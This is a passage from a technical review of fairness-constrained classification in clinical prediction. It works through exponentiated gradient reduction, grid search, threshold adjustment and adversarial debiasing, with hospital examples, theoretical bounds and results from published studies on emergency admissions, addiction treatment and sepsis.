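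Flagging a patient with risk $r$ has an expected loss of $(1-r)+\delta$, and not flagging has an expected loss of $r$. Flagging therefore has the lower expected loss when $r$ exceeds $(1+\delta)/2$. If $\delta$ is 0.2 for group A and $-0.2$ for group B, a learner given each patient's group flags patients above a risk of 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. When $\delta$ is zero, the threshold is 0.5 for both groups.

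### The hospital, round by round

In the hospital example, the algorithm arrives at multipliers of about this size by itself. All the prices start out equal and cancel, so the first round trains the ordinary classifier. Plain error puts the threshold at 50%, not at the hospital's 10%, so this classifier flags only the patients with a 60% risk, who make up 24% of group A and 5% of group B. With $B = 100$, $\eta = 0.02$ and no tolerance, the next rounds go like this:

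| Round | Net multiplier, group A | Threshold, group A | Threshold, group B | Group A flagged | Group B flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 24% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 24% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.152 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.132 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.112 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0% | 5% |
| 6 | 0.092 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 24% | 5% |
| 7 | 0.168 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0% | 5% |

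After that, the multiplier keeps moving back and forth across 0.1, the value at which group A's threshold equals the 60% score. No single one of these classifiers achieves parity, but their average approaches it. In the long run, 5 in every 24 classifiers flag group A's high-risk patients, and all of them flag group B's. Each of the 240 high-risk patients in group A then has a 21% chance of being flagged, so an average of 50 are flagged. That is 5% of group A, the same rate as in group B.

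Error rises from 12.1% to 14.0%. The model now misses 170 of the 200 group A patients with the outcome, up from 56, and group B gains nothing. This levelling down is the optimal solution to the problem as posed, because no longer flagging a patient with a 60% risk adds 0.2 expected errors, whereas flagging one with a 20% risk adds 0.6.

The problem as posed suits a hospital poorly because it weights a false alarm as heavily as a missed case. Agarwal and colleagues note that their results hold for any error measure that averages a score between 0 and 1 over patients. Fairlearn has an `objective` setting for choosing the measure, and the default is the plain error rate. Suppose the hospital treats a missed case as nine times worse than a false alarm, which is what a 10% threshold implies. The starting classifier then flags 40% of group A and 25% of group B. The way to equalize the rates with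 the least weighted error is to flag another 150 people in group B, chosen at random from the 750 with a 4% risk. This finds 6 more cases, adds 144 false alarms, and leaves group A's care unchanged. With the plain error rate, the same data and fairness criterion lead to removing flags from group A instead.

### A learner that cannot see the group

The thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 apply only if the classifier receives group membership as an input. The method needs each patient's group during training to set the costs, but the finished classifier can run without it, unlike Hardt and colleagues' group-specific thresholds, which need the patient's group for each prediction. AIF360 drops the sensitive attribute from the training data by default, whereas Fairlearn trains on whatever columns the developer supplies.

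Without the attribute, two patients with the same record must get the same treatment, so the learner can only respond to the average shift among patients with that record. Let $q$ be the share of them who belong to group A. With the costs above, the threshold becomes

$$0.5 + 0.1\,(2q - 1).$$

The threshold is 0.6 for a record that only group A patients have, 0.4 for one that only group B patients have, and 0.56 when $q$ is 0.8. If the groups were men and women, $q$ would depend largely on height and haemoglobin, and a woman whose record resembled a typical man's would face a threshold close to the men's. Hiding the attribute therefore makes the correction less precise, and patients who are unusual for their group get a threshold close to the other group's.

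If the record contained no information about the group, $q$ would be 0.5 for everyone and the shifts would cancel. No correction would be needed, because a classifier that uses only such records already flags both groups at the same rate.

### What the guarantees cover

Agarwal and colleagues prove one result about the algorithm and another about new patients. After $t$ rounds, the most that either player could still gain is

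$$\nu_t \le \frac{B\ln(K+1)}{\eta t} + \eta\rho^2 B,$$

where $K$ is the number of constraints and $\rho$ is the largest violation that any single classifier could produce. More rounds shrink the first term and a smaller learning rate shrinks the second. With the learning rate set to suit a target $\nu$, the algorithm needs at most $4\rho^2B^2\ln(K+1)/\nu^2$ rounds.

This bound is too loose to be useful in practice. For demographic parity between two groups, with $B = 100$, $\nu = 0.01$ and the general limit $\rho \le 2$, it allows about 2.6 billion training runs. Fairlearn stops after 50 rounds by default. So few rounds can be enough partly because, after each one, Fairlearn also solves a small linear program for the best mixture of the classifiers trained so far. In the hospital example, that program would find the right weights, 5/24 and 19/24, as soon as round 3 had produced the second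 distinct classifier.

The result about new patients applies if they come from the same population as the $n$ patients in the training data. For most families of classifiers it takes the form

$$\operatorname{err}(\hat{Q}) \le \operatorname{err}(Q^*) + 2\nu + \widetilde{O}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right), \qquad \gamma_k(\hat{Q}) \le c_k + \frac{1+2\nu}{B} + \widetilde{O}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n_k}}\right).$$

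$\hat{Q}$ is the mixture the algorithm returns, and $Q^*$ is the most accurate mixture that truly satisfies the limits $c_k$. The $\widetilde{O}$ terms omit constants and the chosen confidence level. With $B = 100$ and $\nu = 0.01$, the optimization itself adds about one percentage point to the permitted violation.

The sampling terms matter more in medicine, because $n_k$ is the size of the smallest set of patients that constraint $k$ averages over. For equalized odds, that set can be the patients with the outcome in the smallest group. The hospital has 2,000 patients but only 100 in group B with the outcome, so sampling error loosens the fairness guarantee about 4.5 times as much as the accuracy guarantee. A method can therefore meet its fairness limits exactly on the training data and still miss them by a wide margin on new patients.

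Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four non-clinical datasets, covering US incomes, reoffending, bar exam results and occupations in the Dutch census. On held-out data, EGR matched or beat reweighing, relabelling and group-specific thresholds, within statistical uncertainty. Error generally varied much less than the fairness gap, although it rose noticeably on the Dutch data. In an AIF360 demonstration on the Adult income data, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 83.4% under equalized-odds constraints for both sex and race. The averaged equalized-odds gap fell from 0.093 to 0.024 between the sexes and from 0.068 to 0.025 between races. The process took 29 training runs.

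### Grid search for a single classifier

Agarwal and colleagues suggest a grid search over the multipliers for users who would accept a larger fairness gap or a few more errors in exchange for one deterministic classifier. The user trains a classifier at each point in the grid and keeps the one with the best tradeoff between error and fairness.

With two groups and demographic parity, the grid has one dimension, because the two shifts must satisfy $p_A\delta_A + p_B\delta_B = 0$ and choosing one fixes the other. The smaller group gets the larger shift. If group B is 10% of patients, a shift of +0.1 in group A comes with a shift of −0.9 in group B, which moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.55 for group A and to 0.05 for group B.

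The grid needs two dimensions for equalized odds between two groups. With four groups, it needs three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds. At ten values per dimension, the six-dimensional grid would take a million training runs. Reweighing is closely related, since its weights correspond to one point on the equalized-odds grid.

Unlike EGR, grid search cannot mix classifiers. In the hospital example (with plain error and moderate shifts), it can return either the classifier that flags 24% of group A, which leaves a 19-point difference from group B, or the one that flags none of group A, which leaves a 5-point difference. Real data are rarely divided into such coarse blocks. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, grid search sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps on the training data, but it performed very much like EGR on the test data.

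### Random decisions

EGR's output is random even after training. According to Fairlearn's documentation, repeated calls with the same patient data may give different answers, and this is intended. Two group A patients with identical records and a 60% risk can therefore receive different decisions, as can one patient whose record is run twice.

The equal flag rates are also averages over many random draws. Among the 240 high-risk patients in group A, the expected number of flags is 50, but the actual number would usually fall between 38 and 62.

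A developer can fix the random seed to make results reproducible. This is safe when a hospital scores patients in a batch, because each patient gets a separate random number. But if the hospital scores patients one at a time and resets the seed before each, every patient gets the same number. In the example, either all 240 patients or none would then be flagged, and parity would be lost.

Retraining adds another kind of arbitrariness, which affects deterministic models too. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) reports that fairness interventions can worsen predictive multiplicity, where models with similar overall performance disagree about individuals, even when the usual accuracy and fairness figures look good. The finding concerns fairness interventions in general, so it does not show how large the effect is for EGR.

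### A share of votes instead of a risk

Clinicians often want a probability, and the toolkits differ in how they handle this. Fairlearn's current documentation for EGR lists `predict`, which returns yes or no, but not `predict_proba`, the usual method for probabilities. An internal function does compute a number between 0 and 1. In an older copy of Fairlearn's code, that function averages the classifiers' yes-or-no predictions using the mixture's weights. `predict` then compares the average with a random number to choose yes or no.

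The number is therefore the patient's chance of being flagged, which can be very different from their chance of being ill. In the hospital example, a group A patient with a 60% risk gets 0.21, while a group B patient with the same risk gets 1. Everyone else gets 0, whether their risk is 4% or 20%.

AIF360 offers a public `predict_proba` for EGR, documented only as "Probability estimates". Since AIF360 wraps Fairlearn's implementation, these are almost certainly the same vote shares. A user relying on the documentation alone could easily mistake them for predicted risks. AUROC figures computed from votes or from hard decisions have distorted some published comparisons.

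Fairlearn keeps the individual classifiers and their weights, so a developer could average the classifiers' risk scores. But training applied the fairness constraints to the classifiers' yes-or-no decisions, so a threshold on the averaged scores is not guaranteed to satisfy them.

Grid search does return a real score, because it keeps one model and Fairlearn returns that model's probabilities. But the model learned those probabilities from reweighted patients. With the weights in the table of costs, a well-fitted model that uses group as an input would give a patient with a true risk of 60% a score of 50% in group A and 69% in group B. Anyone applying a guideline with a fixed risk cutoff would have to recalibrate the scores first.

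### Repeated training and the choice of base learner

Each round calls a base learner, the ordinary training algorithm that the method wraps. A logistic regression on a few thousand patients trains in seconds, so 50 rounds take little time. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* page lists the repeated retraining as a limitation for large datasets or complex models, and adds that convergence can be slow and sensitive to the learning rate and the tolerance. The mixture may also contain many models, and the hospital has to store and validate them all.

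The result depends on how well the base learner solves each weighted problem. The proofs assume that $h_t$ is the best classifier in its family for the current Lagrange multipliers, but real learners only approximate it. Logistic regression minimizes a smooth loss instead of the weighted number of errors, and tree-building software chooses splits one at a time without searching for the best whole tree. If the classifier changes too little when the weights change, the multipliers keep rising and the algorithm can run out of rounds before the fairness gap is small enough. The same constraint can therefore produce different gaps with different base learners, even on the training data.

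Papers disagree on whether a neural network can serve as the base learner. Agarwal and colleagues include neural networks among the families of classifiers the method can use, and their sampling bounds cover them, but their experiments used only logistic regression and boosted trees. Wang and colleagues, in their study of opioid treatment, state that EGR "is not compatible with MLPs" (multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network). They explain that such networks are non-convex and typically don't support stable reweighting of individual patients, so they report EGR results only for their other three model types.

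Neither reason makes the method incompatible with neural networks. The theory requires a learner that finds the best classifier each time. It doesn't require a loss that is convex in the network's weights, because the game is linear in the mixture of classifiers, whatever those classifiers are. Gradient descent on a network doesn't guarantee the best classifier, but neither do the boosted trees that both papers used. To reweight the data, a developer only has to multiply each patient's loss by a number. Wang and colleagues trained the same network with reweighing, which depends on such weights, and the differences between racial groups shrank considerably. Fairlearn requires only that a base learner can fit, predict and accept sample weights. A network from a library without sample weights wouldn't meet this requirement, but that is a limitation of the software rather than the method.

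The practical difficulties are more serious. Training a large imaging model fifty times could be prohibitively expensive. Random starting weights also make each run different, so some of the change between rounds is unrelated to the fairness penalties. A large network can also fit its training data perfectly, with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in every group. The algorithm then finds no violation of equalized odds to correct, however wide the gap is among new patients. Measuring violations on held-out patients would expose the gap, but the standard algorithm measures them on the training set.

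## What theory says about the accuracy cost of group fairness

Some of the accuracy a fairness method loses is unavoidable, because even the best classifier built on the same patient records would lose it in meeting the fairness requirement. The rest of the loss comes from the method. The accuracy-fairness frontier, which is the lowest error any classifier can reach at each size of fairness gap, separates the two. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) measure the frontier as extra error over the best unconstrained classifier, and they stress that this extra error comes from the problem and not the technique.

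In the hospital example, with plain error as the objective, the frontier for demographic parity runs from an error of 12.1% at a 19-point gap in flag rates to 14.0% at no gap. Mixtures of the classifiers at the two ends fill in the straight line between them, so each point removed from the gap adds 0.1 points of error. The grid-search classifier that flags nobody in group A has a 5-point gap and an error of 14.5%. The frontier's error at that gap is 13.5%, so the extra point comes from the method rather than from the fairness constraint.

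### Demographic parity and base rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a minimum error for any classifier that satisfies demographic parity exactly. Let $p_g$ be the base rate in group $g$, $s_g$ the share of the group that the classifier flags, and $e_g$ its error rate there. Each false alarm pushes the number of flagged patients above the number of ill ones, and each missed case pushes it below. The flag rate can therefore differ from the base rate by at most the error rate, so $e_g \ge |s_g - p_g|$. Under demographic parity both groups have the same flag rate $s$, which gives

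$$e_A + e_B \;\ge\; |s - p_A| + |s - p_B| \;\ge\; |p_A - p_B|.$$

If 15% of one group and 9% of another are ill, a classifier that flags the same share of each group must have error rates that add up to at least 6%, so at least one group's error rate is 3% or more. If it flags 12% of each group, both have an error rate of at least 3%. If it flags 9% of each, the lower-risk group can have no errors, but the classifier misses at least 6 of every 15 ill patients in the other group. Overall accuracy can hide these missed cases. If the higher-risk group makes up a tenth of patients, the overall error rate could be as low as 0.6% even though the classifier misses 40% of that group's cases.

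The bound sets a minimum for total error, not for the increase in error, and most clinical models already have a total error well above it. In the hospital, the base rates of 20% and 10% give a minimum of 10%. The ordinary classifier's error rates sum to 24.2%, and enforcing parity raises the sum to 28.0%. That 3.8-point rise can't be calculated from the bound because it depends on how many patients' decisions have to change and how clear-cut their cases were.

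Under approximate parity, each percentage point of difference between the groups' flag rates lowers the bound by one point. With base rates of 15% and 9%, the minimum is 2% for a classifier that leaves a 4-point gap in flag rates, and zero at a gap of 6 points. Zhao and Gordon also prove a version for representations, in which the best possible adversary's score (on the scale of Madras and colleagues) replaces the gap. The minimum error of any classifier built on a representation therefore rises as the encoder hides the group better.

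### Equalized odds and unequal predictability

A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds even when base rates differ between groups, so that difference alone does not force any error. The loss of accuracy comes from imperfect features that predict the outcome better in one group than in the other.

Each group has a set of attainable pairs of true and false positive rates. Every threshold gives one pair, and choosing at random between thresholds gives the pairs in between. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, describe exact equalized odds as a search over the pairs that every group can attain. Suppose the hospital again treats a missed case as nine times worse than a false alarm. The best common pair is then the one group B already has:

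| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, before | 88% | 28% | 24 | 224 |
| Group A, after | 70% | 20% | 60 | 160 |
| Group B, before and after | 70% | 20% | 30 | 180 |

Group A loses 36 detected cases and group B gains none. At a false positive rate of 20%, the hospital could find 80% of group A's cases, but the constraint requires it to discard information until it finds only 70%. Better features for group B would avoid this loss, but no training method can supply them.

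Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, found the same pattern in real data on income and reoffending. They measured how informative a decision is by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which in the hospital example is 60 points for group A and 50 for group B. Across 30 combinations of dataset and random split, exact equalized odds never reduced this measure for the harder-to-predict group, so the whole loss fell on the other group. Tolerating a small gap in error rates between groups reduces the effect. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, a 5-point tolerance removed the need to randomize any decisions.

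Equalized odds and demographic parity also pull against each other when base rates differ. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, write the difference in flag rates as

$$p_A\,\Delta\text{TPR} + (1-p_A)\,\Delta\text{FPR} + (p_A - p_B)(\text{TPR}_B - \text{FPR}_B).$$

The three terms in the hospital's original 15-point gap are 3.6, 6.4 and 5.0 points. Equalized odds removes the first two and leaves the third. To close the gap completely, the hospital would have to give group A a lower true or false positive rate than group B.

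Rivas and Frank saw such a reversal on the Adult income data, in small neural networks trained to withstand slight changes to their inputs. Limiting the demographic parity gap reduced it from 18.3 to 10.0 points. Men's true positive rate went from 8.7 points above women's to 8.7 points below, and balanced accuracy fell from 77.5% to 74.3%. These are averages of only three runs, but they illustrate why the gap in missed cases may be no smaller when a study reports a smaller demographic parity gap.

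### Calibration and equal error rates

When base rates differ, a positive result can mean different things in two groups even if the test's error rates are equal. In the groups with base rates of 15% and 9%, for example, a test might have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. Among 1,000 patients in the higher-risk group, it would flag 120 who are ill and 85 who are not, so a flagged patient would have a 59% chance of being ill. Among 1,000 in the lower-risk group, it would flag 72 who are ill and 91 who are not, and the chance would be 44%.

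The general conflict, which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2017, follows from a short calculation. A calibrated score has an average equal to the base rate in each group. Suppose ill patients have the same average score $m_1$ in both groups, and healthy patients have the same average $m_0$. Then $p_g = p_g m_1 + (1-p_g)m_0$ for each group, and subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

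$$p_A - p_B = (p_A - p_B)(m_1 - m_0).$$

If the base rates differ, $m_1 - m_0$ must equal 1. Every ill patient must then score 100% and every healthy patient 0%, which only a perfect model can achieve.

Demographic parity on the scores conflicts with calibration even more directly. Adversarial debiasing that fully succeeds gives both groups the same distribution of scores, and so the same average. If that average is 12% and the groups' actual rates are 15% and 9%, the scores understate risk by an average of 3 points in the first group and overstate it by 3 points in the second.

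The conflict concerns the scores, so a hospital can keep calibrated scores and apply a different threshold to each group. The decisions can then come close to equalized odds, and a doctor can still see the original risk score. Adversarial debiasing changes the scores themselves, so it doesn't keep them separate from the fairness adjustment.

### The best fair classifier is a set of thresholds

Menon and Williamson worked out what the classifiers on the frontier look like. Let $r(x)$ be the true risk of a patient with record $x$, $c$ the ordinary threshold, and $q(x)$ the probability that a patient with this record belongs to group A. For demographic parity, the optimal rule flags the patient when

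$$r(x) > c + \lambda\,\big(q(x) - \bar{c}\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction and $\bar{c}$ is a constant. If the record includes the group, $q(x)$ is always 0 or 1, and the rule reduces to one fixed threshold per group. Otherwise the threshold varies from patient to patient. The rule that the reductions method learned without the sensitive attribute, $0.5 + 0.1(2q-1)$, has exactly this form, with $\lambda = 0.2$ and $c = \bar{c} = 0.5$. For equal opportunity the correction multiplies the risk instead of shifting the threshold.

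The same analysis gives the unavoidable increase in expected loss. If a missed case has weight $1-c$ and a false alarm has weight $c$, each patient whose decision changes adds $|r(x) - c|$. At a 10% threshold, newly flagging someone with an 8% risk adds 0.02, while no longer flagging someone with a 60% risk adds 0.5. The increase is small when many patients are near the threshold and large when the fairness requirement can be met only by changing decisions for patients far from it. There is no increase if the best unconstrained classifier already meets the requirement.

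Later work extends the threshold result. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) covers errors with unequal weights, more than two groups and other criteria, including equal opportunity. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) studies how well a finite sample can recover the optimal rule. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) add predictive parity, which requires flagged people to have the same probability of the outcome in every group. On reoffending and income data, their thresholds approximately met demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, with nearly the smallest possible loss of accuracy. The impossibility results rule out meeting all three exactly, so a tolerance of a few points can make a real difference. Jiang and Dobriban warn that estimating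 the thresholds can be very sensitive to noise, which matters for hospitals with few cases in the smallest group.

### Adjusting thresholds instead of retraining

If the best fair classifier just applies thresholds to the true risk, a developer could train the most accurate model possible and adjust its thresholds afterwards. Cruz and Hardt compared this approach with specialised fairness methods, including EGR and grid search. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, five from US census surveys and one from a survey of healthcare use.

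Earlier comparisons were often uneven because a fairness method might start from a better underlying model or meet a looser fairness limit. Cruz and Hardt addressed the first problem by "unprocessing" every model, which means choosing group thresholds for accuracy alone to measure how good its scores are. They picked the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data and adjusted its thresholds to meet each equalized-odds limit in turn. On test data, this single model matched or beat every other model at every limit, within the confidence intervals. EGR was among the best of the methods that apply fairness constraints during training, but with boosted trees it took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

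On three of the five census tasks, a fairness method produced the most accurate model, and on one of those three the method was grid search. Fairness training can therefore produce good scores, but on these data setting the thresholds was enough to trade accuracy against fairness.

How far this carries over to medicine depends on several conditions:

- Group thresholds need each patient's group at the moment of decision, so a hospital that doesn't record race reliably, or doesn't want to use it, can't apply them.
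- The scores must be close to the true risks. Cruz and Hardt think boosted trees come close on large tables of data, and their datasets had between 49,000 and 2.3 million rows. Many hospital cohorts are far smaller.
- They did not test images or text, where a network might learn poor features for one group that no threshold can repair.
- They did not test adversarial debiasing, so the result is direct evidence only about the reductions method.

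When the group is unavailable at decision time, there is more reason to use training methods, although retraining is still not the only option. Menon and Williamson trained one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the group, then combined them with the formula above, so changing $\lambda$ requires no further training. On a small credit dataset, this approach was generally competitive with a method that builds the constraint into training.

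### Avoidable costs in adversarial training and reductions

Zhao and Gordon's own experiment suggests how much an adversary can add to the unavoidable cost. They trained a network on the Adult data, where the base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, with an adversary on its last hidden layer:

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Demographic parity gap |
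|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

Raising the weight to 5 closes most of the gap and lowers accuracy by less than one point. In the last row, the gap narrows by only another 0.4 points, while the error rises by another 3.5 points. A developer could have reached the same gap by using the weight-5 model for a random seven eighths of people and predicting a low income for the rest. That would have given an error of about 17.6%, so at least 2.5 points of the last row's 20.1% error came from the training, not the fairness requirement.

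An adversary that aims to make the representation fair in every sense has an impossible goal. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if base rates differ, features that satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds carry no information about the outcome. For a yes-or-no decision, they also prove that in each group

$$|\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}| \;\le\; \frac{\text{gap in flag rates} + \text{larger of the TPR and FPR gaps}}{|p_A - p_B|}.$$

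The theoretical minimum is small when base rates are fairly close. With base rates of 15% and 9%, a model whose true positive rate stays 60 points above its false positive rate needs gaps that total only 3.6 points. In the experiments, however, most adversarial encoders and other fair-feature methods retained much less information than the bound allowed. EGR came close to the frontier at tight tolerances. That frontier used group-specific thresholds, which a model without access to the group can't always match. None of the three datasets was clinical.

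The form of the objective may be one reason for the difference. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (Wei and Niethammer, 2021) points out that many methods minimize error plus a weighted measure of unfairness. If the frontier for single networks bends inwards, no weight reaches the part inside the bend, and raising the weight can make the model jump from accurate and unfair to fair and inaccurate. Adversarial training without the projection also uses a weighted sum. EGR avoids the problem by mixing classifiers, which fills in the bend but makes its decisions random.

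### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All these costs assume that the recorded outcome is the true one. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, showed that when it is not, a fairness constraint can make a classifier more accurate. Suppose 300 patients in group B have records that point to a disease, and 200 of them have it. Doctors miss half of those cases, so the data list 100 patients as ill and 200 as healthy:

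| Decision for the 300 patients | Errors against the records | Errors against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 100 | 200 |
| Flag everybody | 200 | 100 |

Ordinary training flags nobody. Equal opportunity makes that choice expensive, because a true positive rate of zero in group B would require zero in group A as well, where the diagnoses are sound. Blum and Stangl proved that the classifier with the lowest recorded error under equal opportunity is then the truly best one, provided group A is large enough and the outcomes are not too noisy. For missed diagnoses, the main condition is

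$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu) - \eta\big] > 0.$$

Here $r$ is group B's share of patients, $\eta$ is the share of patients whose true outcome differs from the best possible prediction, and $\nu$ is the share of ill patients in group B recorded as healthy. With the example's values of $\eta = 1/3$ and $\nu = 1/2$, the condition holds whenever group B is less than half of all patients.

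Whether a fairness criterion allows the best classifier depends on how the data are biased. If doctors miss cases at random, the recorded true positive rate stays correct, because flagged and unflagged patients who are ill are equally likely to be missed. But the recorded false positive rate is wrong, because a flagged patient with a missed diagnosis counts as a false alarm. Equalized odds, which requires both rates to be equal across groups, therefore rules out the best classifier. If ill patients in group B are missing from the data instead of mislabelled, equalized odds allows the best classifier but demographic parity does not.

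The proof also assumes equal true base rates, equally noisy outcomes in both groups and unlimited data. The assumption that cases are missed at random is a strong one in medicine, where doctors probably miss mild or unusual cases more often. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends the recovery results to more general data distributions and families of classifiers.

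Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested the missing-patient case with Fairlearn's grid search and an equalized-odds constraint. They simulated data, deleted some of a minority group's positive cases, and measured how often the trained model agreed with the best possible classifier. Agreement averaged 84% with 300 training examples, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000, for a model with only seven parameters. At 3,000 examples, the ordinary model did better when 20% or fewer of the minority's positive cases were missing. The constraint also failed to recover the best classifier when true base rates differed between groups, as they do for many diseases. Adjusting group thresholds after training gave very similar results in the original experiment, so the benefit comes from the constraint, not the reductions method in particular.

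Researchers who have only the recorded outcomes can't detect this benefit. In the example of 300 patients, switching from the worse decision to the better one would appear to double the error, from 100 to 200.

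## Experiments that ran both methods on the same patients

Three papers report adversarial and reductions models trained on the same patients, covering four clinical prediction tasks in total. Each paper introduced a new fairness method and used adversarial debiasing and reductions as baselines, so none was designed to compare those two with each other. The reductions models have the lower AUROC on all four tasks, so by that measure reductions loses more accuracy. When the loss is calculated from sensitivity and specificity instead, adversarial debiasing loses more on one task, and the difference between the methods is smaller on the other three.

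### Emergency admissions in Boston and Singapore

Liu and colleagues predicted which emergency patients would be admitted to hospital. An earlier version of the paper, *Fairness-Aware Interpretable Modeling (FAIM) for Trustworthy Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2024), describes data from 418,100 emergency visits in Boston and 1,716,830 in Singapore. The models used information available at triage, such as age, race, sex, vital signs, the triage score and the number of hospital stays or emergency visits in the past year. A random 20% of each dataset served as the test set.

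The groups combined race and sex, which gave ten groups in Boston and eight in Singapore. Admission rates differed a lot by race. In Boston, 53% of visits by White patients ended in admission, compared with 35% for Hispanic patients. In Singapore, the rates were 41% for Chinese patients and 24% for patients in the "other" category. Clinicians decide whom to admit, so a true positive here is a patient whom the model flagged and the hospital admitted, whether or not the admission was necessary.

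The ordinary model and the reductions method both used logistic regression. The adversarial model, which the paper calls Adnet, was a neural network. *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* introduced it for rapid COVID-19 diagnosis. Liu and colleagues' own method, FAIM, generates hundreds of logistic regressions that perform almost as well as the best one and picks the fairest. The equalized-odds gap in the table is the larger of the TPR and FPR ranges across all the groups.

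| | Boston: AUROC | Boston: gap | Singapore: AUROC | Singapore: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.790 | 0.316 | 0.804 | 0.299 |
| Race and sex removed | 0.787 | 0.159 | 0.803 | 0.252 |
| Reweighing | 0.789 | 0.206 | 0.803 | 0.244 |
| FAIM | 0.786 | 0.147 | 0.802 | 0.234 |
| Reductions | 0.706 | 0.037 | 0.664 | 0.036 |
| Adversarial network | 0.743 | 0.189 | 0.748 | 0.357 |

Only the reductions method brought the gap close to zero. The adversarial network did worse than deleting race and sex from the inputs, in both hospitals and on both measures. In Singapore its gap was wider than the ordinary model's, because its true positive rates ranged over 36 percentage points across the eight groups, compared with 30 for the ordinary model.

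Most of the ordinary model's gap came from race. In Boston, its true positive rates differed by up to 25 points between races and by 7 points between the sexes. In Singapore, the differences were 26 points between races and 1.5 points between the sexes.

These test sets are large (about 84,000 visits in Boston and 343,000 in Singapore), and the 95% confidence intervals for AUROC extend at most 0.004 on either side of the estimate. Differences of this size can't be explained by which patients happened to be in the test sets. But the intervals don't account for variation between training runs, which can be large for an adversarial network.

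Liu and colleagues also tried the method of Hardt and colleagues, which adjusts decisions after training to achieve equalized odds. It more than doubled the gap, to 0.734 in Boston and 0.685 in Singapore. They suggest that the method's randomness and the number of groups caused this. But even the smallest Boston group had hundreds of admitted patients, so random decisions alone are very unlikely to have produced a 73-point gap. Something probably went wrong when they applied the method to so many groups, and the same could be true of the adversarial network.

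### Addiction treatment and deaths from sepsis

Wang and Yang, two researchers at Drexel University, wrote the other two papers. In their paper on multi-attribute fairness, they used records of 10,673 patients from the Hazelden Betty Ford Foundation, a US addiction-treatment provider, to predict who would fail to complete treatment. They also predicted death among 9,349 patients with sepsis at the Boston hospital that supplied Liu and colleagues' data. Race had two categories, White and non-White, and the gap is the average of the TPR and FPR differences. These gaps are therefore much smaller than Liu and colleagues' gaps and aren't comparable with them.

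Wang and Yang trained each method three times: once for fairness by race, once by sex and once by both. The results for addiction treatment were:

| Model and fairness target | AUROC | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.8640 | 0.0513 | 0.0574 |
| Adversarial, race | 0.8635 | 0.0402 | 0.0652 |
| Adversarial, sex | 0.8602 | 0.0612 | 0.0392 |
| Adversarial, both | 0.8615 | 0.0395 | 0.0455 |
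| Reductions, race | 0.8472 | 0.0205 | 0.0592 |
| Reductions, sex | 0.8489 | 0.0575 | 0.0212 |
| Reductions, both | 0.8265 | 0.0262 | 0.0315 |

Adversarial debiasing removed about a fifth to a third of each targeted gap and left AUROC almost unchanged. The reductions method removed about half to two thirds but lowered AUROC more. Adding the second attribute barely changed the adversarial model's AUROC but lowered the reductions model's by another 0.02.

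For sepsis, the ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.7467, a race gap of 0.0753 and a sex gap of 0.0351. The table shows the gaps that each model targeted:

| Fairness target | Adversarial: AUROC | Adversarial: gap | Reductions: AUROC | Reductions: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.7312 | 0.0468 | 0.7185 | 0.0212 |
| Sex | 0.7465 | 0.0248 | 0.7232 | 0.0141 |
| Race and sex | 0.7385 | race 0.0492, sex 0.0395 | 0.7052 | race 0.0245, sex 0.0282 |

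Training for fairness by sex or race alone tended to widen the gap on the other attribute. In the addiction data, this happened with all four single-attribute models. For example, the race gap rose from 0.0513 to 0.0612 when the adversarial model targeted sex. For sepsis, targeting sex raised the race gap from 0.0753 to 0.0862 with the adversarial method and to 0.0838 with reductions. Targeting race with the adversarial method raised the sex gap from 0.0351 to 0.0455. Even the adversarial model that targeted both attributes had a slightly wider sex gap than the ordinary model.

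### How firm the Drexel figures are

Most of these changes are small compared with the noise in the data. Only 183 non-White patients in the addiction data are in the positive class, so a 20% test set contains about 37 of them. If the model's decision changes for one of those patients, the group's true positive rate moves by 2.7 percentage points and the averaged race gap by up to 0.0135. The race gaps of the two models that targeted both attributes differ by 0.0133, which is about as much as one patient can change the gap.

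Even a model with truly equal error rates would show a gap in a test set this small. With true positive rates around 80% and false positive rates around 20%, the race gap would average roughly 0.04 by chance alone, and the estimate for sepsis is about the same. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more reliable because all the methods are tested on the same patients, but an individual change of 0.01 means little.

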